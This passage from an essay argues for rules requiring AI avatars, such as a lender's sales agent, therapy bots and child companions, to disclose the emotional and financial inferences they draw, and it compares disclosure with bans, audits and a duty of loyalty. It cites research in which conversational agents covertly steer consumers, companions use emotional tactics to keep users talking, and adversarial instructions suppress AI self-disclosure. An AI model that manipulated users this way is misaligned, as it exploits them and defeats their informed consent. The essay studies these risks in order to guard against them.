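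Scale is another difference, though it isn't among the seven. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) calls the human salesperson the closest comparison to a conversational agent, but says the significant difference is that an agent could influence millions of consumers at once. A salesperson who misreads a flat voice makes one mistake, while a lender's software can repeat it with every customer who has a flat voice. Scale also makes disclosure more practical. Salespeople couldn't report every hunch, because they don't notice many of their own, but a company can design software to log its conclusions.

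The comparison with salespeople therefore shows that an avatar does not owe disclosure simply because it is artificial. An avatar that smiles back at a customer and keeps no record owes her little more than a shop assistant does. But a human loan officer who receives software assessments of her through an earpiece, such as "hesitant" and "short of money", should have to tell her about it. The duty arises because a company measures her systematically and applies what it learns to other people, while she gets nothing comparable in return.

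### What disclosure costs

An avatar that interrupted customers every time it drew a conclusion would be very annoying. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chatbots with memory. Eight discussed a control on each message for choosing whether the chatbot should remember it, and four of the eight didn't want it. One explained that nobody can know in advance when a fact will become relevant. Five discussed a visible record of what the chatbot had stored and where the information in an answer came from, and all five liked it.

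Twelve people can't represent everyone, but their reasons also support giving an avatar's users a log they can open, rather than interrupting them. The notices that users do see can be short. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) concludes that even partial disclosures can improve people's decisions if people can understand and act on them. It studied disclosures about the quality of AI systems, not about what the systems infer, but "this offer used an estimate of your finances" is also a notice that users can understand and act on.

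False authority is a harder problem, because people sometimes trust a machine's account of their feelings over their own. The lender can reduce this risk by showing the error rate or by asking the customer how she feels before showing her the label. If it can do neither, it has a reason to withhold the label from its avatar as well, since a label too unreliable to show a customer is usually too unreliable to use in dealing with her.

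The distress that disclosure can cause is a reason to time it carefully, and perhaps to let people decline to know, as doctors do with some genetic tests, but it is a weaker reason for secrecy. If a customer would be upset to learn that a lender had judged her lonely, she would be upset largely because the lender made that judgement and used it, which it did whether or not she finds out.

Disclosure can also help customers game a system by telling them what it looks for. In a sale, this is ordinary bargaining, and a lender has no special right to see customers' true reactions. Gaming is a more serious problem when the inference protects someone, because a suicidal person, for example, could learn which signs to hide.

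Companies will also say that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Wachter and Mittelstadt consider this one of the main legal barriers to their proposal, since European law on intellectual property and trade secrets protects models and may protect the inferences too. They suggest that companies justify their methods to regulators or to the people affected, without giving those people control over how models are built. The customer can dispute the inference that she is "short of money" without seeing the model's weights. A use disclosure does reveal which tactic works on whom, which is commercially valuable, but the lender has a poor claim to hide a tactic from customers if it works only while they are unaware of it.

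Lenders might lose business too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people who learned afterwards that a conversational agent had manipulated them thought less of the products they had chosen. People who had used a search page instead showed no such change. A lender could fairly worry that disclosure would lead customers to reject suitable loans. But if customers had trusted the avatar because they didn't know what it was doing, the loss of that trust shouldn't count against telling them.

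The most serious drawback is that companies can treat a notice as permission to infer. A lender could announce that its avatar "may analyse your expressions to improve our service" and then treat everyone who stays as having agreed to everything. Mainz's principle would make this easier, because a customer who knowingly leaves her camera on has arguably given the lender legitimate access to the images and to anything that can be inferred from them. But as Wachter and Mittelstadt argue, people's expectations don't justify a practice. If every lender posted the same notice, customers would come to expect emotional analysis, but it would be no more acceptable than before. A duty to disclose therefore needs a rule that disclosing an inference is no defence for drawing or using it.

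With that rule, the burden of giving users a short notice, a log they can open and an explanation of any changed offer seems acceptable for most avatars, but the burden of continuously displaying labels doesn't.

### Alternatives to disclosure

A company could choose not to make inferences, which would leave it with nothing to disclose. The lender, for instance, can sell car loans without guessing at anyone's mood. A less drastic option is to use a system that makes a prediction only when it has enough evidence. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) describes one that forecasts emotions, mostly from text, with a statistical limit on the average loss, a measure of error, across whole conversations.

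The researchers point out that that limit doesn't apply to the predictions the system does make. Suppose software gives no label to 90 customers out of 100 and mislabels 5 of the other 10. It mislabels only 5 percent of customers, but half of its labels are wrong, and that is the figure a labelled customer needs. The researchers still recommend telling people that the system is monitoring them and having a person review predictions with serious consequences.

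Processing data on the user's own device limits who receives them. Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025) states that the Vision Pro headset, which people control partly by looking at things, doesn't share eye input with apps, websites or Apple. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where You Look Is Personal*, the headset transmits only the final selection, when the user taps her fingers together, and this was not standard practice in the industry. People care who receives their data. Taheri and colleagues cite an American Foundation for the Blind survey in which 60 percent said they would rather have an AI than a person read them sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of disabled respondents said they would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images.

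Apple's approach works for gaze because an app needs to know only which button the user chose. A lender using a sales avatar, however, wants to know what the avatar infers about the customer. Software could keep every image on the customer's laptop and still send the lender the word "hesitant". Keeping that word on the laptop too would prevent other people from learning it, but the avatar could still use it to pressure her.

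Rosenberg would directly ban some ways of influencing users. In the chapter on augmented reality, Rosenberg proposes prohibiting real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive impact, limiting emotion tracking, and requiring that users be told clearly whenever a system monitors their emotional reactions. In the earlier paper on conversational agents, Rosenberg suggests also banning companies from storing data on which tactics work on which person. Another proposal would outlaw avatars that blend some of the user's own facial features into their faces to gain trust. A duty to disclose inferences would not cover this, because an avatar can copy a user's features without inferring anything about the user.

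The ban on feedback loops needs careful drafting. In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Rosenberg says regulators should bar AI from using people's verbal and emotional reactions to target them. Read literally, that could stop an avatar from answering a customer who objects that the loan is too expensive. A narrower rule could let the avatar respond to what she says but forbid it from choosing offers or sales tactics based on her face, her tone or an estimate of her mood. Regulators could also examine what the lender trained the avatar to maximise. The ban on storing tactics that work on particular people is easier to enforce, because an inspector can look for the records. Both bans would protect customers who never read a notice.

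A duty of loyalty would require the lender to use what it infers in the customer's interest, much as a lawyer must use what a client reveals. If the avatar concluded that she was short of money, it could mention a cheaper car but couldn't steer her towards a loan that served only the lender. Her interest may be hard to determine, however. The longer loan costs her $2,500 more, but if she can't afford $498 a month, it may save her from defaulting. Someone would have to judge from the facts which loan was better for her, and she could hardly bring a complaint without knowing what the avatar had concluded. A duty of loyalty therefore works better together with disclosure than as a replacement for it.

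Outside auditors can run a thousand conversations with and without a flat voice and compare the offers, which no customer can do. Relying on avatars to report on themselves would be risky, because current AI systems don't reliably disclose even that they are AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested this across different media and uses, and found that disclosure failed in common uses and that adversarial instructions easily suppressed it. Wachter and Mittelstadt also argue that companies shouldn't be the only judges of whether their inferences are proportionate. But an audit shows how a system treats customers in general, so it wouldn't tell a particular customer that the avatar had labelled her.

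### Five cases

The right disclosure depends on who gains from an inference, whether the user can check it and what happens if it is wrong. The table shows how the four kinds of disclosure apply to the sales avatar and four other systems.

| System | Notice of operation | Category disclosure | Content disclosure | Use disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-drowsiness monitor | In the manual and on the dashboard | Drowsiness or distraction | At once, as a warning | Only if the data serve another purpose |
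| Sales avatar | Before the camera starts | Yes, including finances | On request, and before she signs if it changed the offer | Yes, beside the standard offer |
| Coach for an autistic user | When the user sets it up | The user chooses the categories | Yes, in a format the user chooses | When it changes the training |
| Therapy avatar that detects suicide risk | Before the first session | Yes, including suicide risk | As a question, with a person available | In advance: whom it alerts, and when |
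| Child's companion | To parent and child | To the parent, and in simple words to the child | Sparingly, to either | To the parent, but limits on use matter more |

The drowsiness monitor is the easiest case. The European Commission (2021) set out technical rules for these systems, which all new vehicles in the EU have needed since 7 July 2024. Another European Commission regulation, of 13 July 2023, covers distraction warnings, which became mandatory in all new vehicles on 7 July 2026. Content disclosure is the whole point of a drowsiness monitor, which would be useless if it didn't alert the driver. The ability to contest errors matters little here, because tired people are poor judges of their own tiredness and a false alarm causes only a moment's annoyance. Autonomy isn't decisive either, since a drowsy driver also endangers other people on the road.

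The EU rules also stop the car from passing the data to third parties and require it to delete the data after processing. Without those limits, a delivery company might count its drivers' drowsiness warnings and use the count to decide whom to dismiss. The drivers would then need to know about this and be able to dispute the count.

In the case of the sales avatar, the arguments from autonomy, fairness and the correction of errors mostly support the same conclusion, but they don't always apply to the same customers. A customer whom the avatar correctly labels "short of money" has no error to correct, though she has the strongest complaint about fairness. If the avatar instead offers hesitant customers a lower interest rate, they benefit from the inference. The customers who sounded confident and paid full price then have the fairness complaint, but they would never think to ask what the avatar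 had concluded about them. A use disclosure should therefore go to every customer whose price depended on an inference, including those whose price the system left unchanged.

The coach differs from the sales avatar because its user may want the inference. In *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (Zohar, Benhamou and Laban, 2026), five autistic men spent 90 minutes discussing a robot for practising social situations. One brought up alexithymia, difficulty identifying one's own feelings, which affects an estimated 50 to 65 percent of autistic adults. Another suggested the robot could infer his mood from the music he was playing, so he wouldn't have to describe how he felt.

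For such a user, autonomy favours content disclosure, because knowing what he feels helps him decide what to do. But he may be less able than most people to tell when the coach is wrong, and software trained mostly on non-autistic faces may often be wrong about him. The coach could first show him signals, such as "You spoke faster and stopped looking up", and let him interpret them before it offers a label. Zohar and colleagues themselves call this kind of inference technically fragile in open-ended conversation and recommend human supervision.

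The five men disagreed about format, with one rejecting scores and another preferring numbers. The group's notes favoured immediate feedback for serious mistakes and a review at the end for small ones. The men agreed that the robot should stay away from dates and other private moments, even if it recorded nothing. One offered a rule of thumb for when to keep it away: "Any situation where you wouldn't take your mother". So a user who wants a coach to read his face during practice may not want it to do so elsewhere.

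*NeuroWise* (2026) avoids part of the problem by training non-autistic people, who practise talking to a simulated autistic partner and see an estimate of the partner's stress. Because the partner is simulated, a wrong estimate does not misdescribe a real person's feelings, but it could still teach users something false about autistic people.

A therapy avatar that detects suicide risk creates a sharper conflict. In a 2018 summary of their argument, Wachter and Mittelstadt say Facebook may be able to infer that a user is about to attempt suicide. Facebook's users haven't asked it to assess their mental health. Someone who opens a therapy avatar has asked for help, but she hasn't agreed to let it phone her family. To respect her autonomy, the company must tell her before the first session that the avatar looks for signs of suicide risk, and whom it will alert. But this notice may lead her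 to hide those signs, so a company concerned only with catching every case might prefer to say nothing. That would be short-sighted, because people who learn of the system from an unexpected call to a relative are unlikely to confide in it again.

Telling the user during the session that "the system has concluded that you are at risk of suicide" would be a cruel way to disclose a guess that is probably wrong. A clinician with the same suspicion would ask her directly whether she was thinking of killing herself, and the avatar could do the same or bring in a person who can. Asking reveals the suspicion without presenting it as a finding. Her answer can't settle the matter, because people in danger sometimes deny it. The right to contest an inference is therefore weaker here than in the loan case, and a human should decide what to do when her answer contradicts the software's inference.

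Other disclosures in therapy raise fewer problems. *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends stronger notices in mental health, education and care, telling users that the system may simulate emotional understanding but doesn't replace human support. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) suggests showing users which of their statements informed each response. It warns that a model may pick up on someone's cultural background and make stereotyped assumptions about their family. A user who could see which of her statements led to such an assumption about her mother could correct it.

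Disclosure to the user does the least good when the user of an AI companion is a child. A six-year-old can't weigh a notice about emotion recognition, and if a toy wrongly tells her "You're sad", she may learn the wrong name for what she feels. Her parents can decide for her whether to allow the inferences at all. But if the companion also told them everything it inferred, it would be monitoring her on their behalf, and her claim to privacy grows stronger as she gets older. A sensible compromise would be to tell parents what kinds of inferences the companion makes and alert them to any serious danger, but not to report a teenager's other moods.

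The fairness argument is strongest for children, because the gap between a company and a child is wider than any on Rosenberg's list. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, emotional tactics kept even adults talking after they had said goodbye. If an AI companion has learned that a child stays longer when it sounds hurt, a rule against using her emotions to keep her talking would do more to stop it than any explanation given to her or her parents.
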